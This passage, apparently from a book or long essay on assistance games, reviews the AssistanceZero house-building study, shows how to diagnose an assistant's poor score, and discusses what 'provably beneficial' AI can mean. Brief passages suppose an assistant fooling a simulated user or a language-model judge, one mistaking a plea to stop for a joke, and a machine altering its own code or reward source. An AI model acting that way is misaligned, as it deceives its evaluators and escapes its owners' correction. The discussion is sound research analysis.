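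They compared this assistant with two others. One had learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, much as a coding tool predicts the next line. The other had gone through the same training and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. In simulation, the results were as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
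|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which is difficult to apply to single building actions. It is hard to judge, for instance, whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

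Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built one assigned house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant they had. They needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

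The design relies mainly on planted objectives, even in the test with real people, who built the house they were assigned. The helpfulness ratings add human judgement, in a setting where people are hard to mislead because every block is visible. The results are good evidence that AssistanceZero helps people build assigned houses better than the two alternatives do, but they don't show how close it comes to the best program for its hardware. The expert's higher rating suggests room for improvement, but the expert's performance isn't an upper limit, and the expert doesn't run on the same hardware.

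Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models. Researchers would collect written descriptions of tasks, have one model play a user with one of those tasks, and have another judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge knows the task. For programming, the objective could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. Researchers would still have to express the objective as a description or a set of tests, and a judge that is a language model can also be misled.

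### Finding the cause of a poor score

Suppose an assistant shreds papers that its owner needed. It may have run out of time before it finished interpreting the evidence. Its prior may have given the right objective almost no probability, or its model of the person may have led it to mistake a plea to stop for a joke. All three failures score −10, but each needs a different remedy.

With a planted objective, researchers can change one thing at a time. They can tell the assistant θ, give it more computation, replace its model of the person with the one that generates the person's behaviour, or replace its prior with the distribution from which they draw θ. In the following invented figures, four assistants each score 4 on the office task for different reasons.

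| Change | Slow to infer θ | Slow to plan the work | Wrong prior | Wrong model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reveal θ | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Add computation | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Correct the model of the person | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Correct the prior | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Revealing θ identifies the assistant that is slow to plan, because knowing what the owner wants barely helps it. The other three assistants' scores rise to 10, but that rise doesn't prove a fault, because even a faultless assistant scores only 9 when it has to wait for evidence. Giving the assistants more computation then identifies the one that is slow to infer θ. The extra computation slightly harms the assistant with the wrong model of the owner, because that assistant follows its mistaken model more exactly.

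An assistant can be both slow and wrong about the prior. Correcting only one of these faults may not help, so researchers may have to try corrections in combination.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran versions of several of these tests. PPO succeeded when the houses were visible, so its problem was not the building itself. Turning off AssistanceZero's search after training did not lower its score, so it was not limited by too little search during play, although the test did not measure the effect of computation during training. A version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, as one would expect if evidence about the house accumulates over time. The researchers also trained assistants on each of the eight models of human play and paired them with all the other models. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models generally did worst, and those trained with piKL models did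 best. None of these tests examined a wrong prior, because the unfamiliar test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

The cause of a poor score also matters for bounded optimality. An assistant that scores 4 because its machine is slow may still run the best program for that machine. A higher score on a faster machine doesn't count against the program, because bounded optimality compares programs on the same machine. But if a different prior would raise the score to 9 on the same hardware, the original program was not bounded-optimal for the owners it actually serves.

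Most of these tests can't be run with a real owner, because nobody can reveal θ or supply the correct model of the person. The designer can still add computation. If that doesn't help, the fault may lie in the prior, the model of the person or the performance measure, and the owner's behaviour alone may not show which.

### What "provably beneficial" can mean

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, describes its aim as AI that is "provably beneficial". In 1995, Russell and Subramanian similarly wanted a property that a system could provably have, that it would also have in reality, and that people would care about. A proof can establish the property only for the system as described mathematically.

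In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches a theorem he hopes for, that a machine with certain components and learning methods would very probably behave in a way that is very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same physical and computational capabilities could achieve. This is close to an approximate form of bounded optimality, with value for humans as the performance measure. Russell does not ask for truly optimal behaviour, which he considers almost certainly impossible to compute, and he says such a theorem is a long way off for intelligent machines in the real world.

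Any such theorem will be conditional. It might state that regret is below some limit with high probability if θ belongs to a certain class, people behave in one of certain ways, and the machine works as specified. Russell acknowledges that if the assumptions are false, the proof is about an imaginary world. He compares them to the assumption engineers make when they calculate the forces in a structure as if its beams were rigid. The engineers' result still holds well enough if the real beams bend only slightly.

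Some results about assistants tolerate small errors in their assumptions. Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's judgements identify the objective, a small error in the designer's model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred objective. For other assumptions, even a small violation can do harm. If the prior gives the true objective a probability of zero, more evidence cannot correct it, and in Carey's example one wrong sign made the average outcome negative.

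A proof of near-optimality may also fail to show that an assistant helps. Suppose outcomes range from 0, a catastrophe, to 1, the best achievable, and people manage 0.7 without an assistant. A guarantee of 63 per cent of the best score, like the one for repeated assistance games with observed rewards, allows an outcome of 0.63, which is worse than no assistant. A limit on regret, the gap between the assistant's score and that of the best program, is more useful. The machine can always run a program that does nothing, so the best program does at least as well as that one. An assistant within 0.05 of the best is therefore at most 0.05 worse than one that does nothing.

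An evaluator can test whether people are better off with an assistant than without it, even if the optimum is unknown, because the test only compares two programs, one of which does nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues made this comparison by also having participants build alone. For a narrow task with visible results, such a test can give good evidence of benefit. A proof can extend the conclusion to untested cases if its assumptions hold there.

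Proofs of this kind usually treat the program as separate from the world it acts on. Russell points out that this assumption may fail as machines become more capable. A real program runs on hardware that is part of that world, so the machine might alter its own code or its source of reward. Russell compares this to attacks on encryption that exploit the physical device and leave the mathematics intact.
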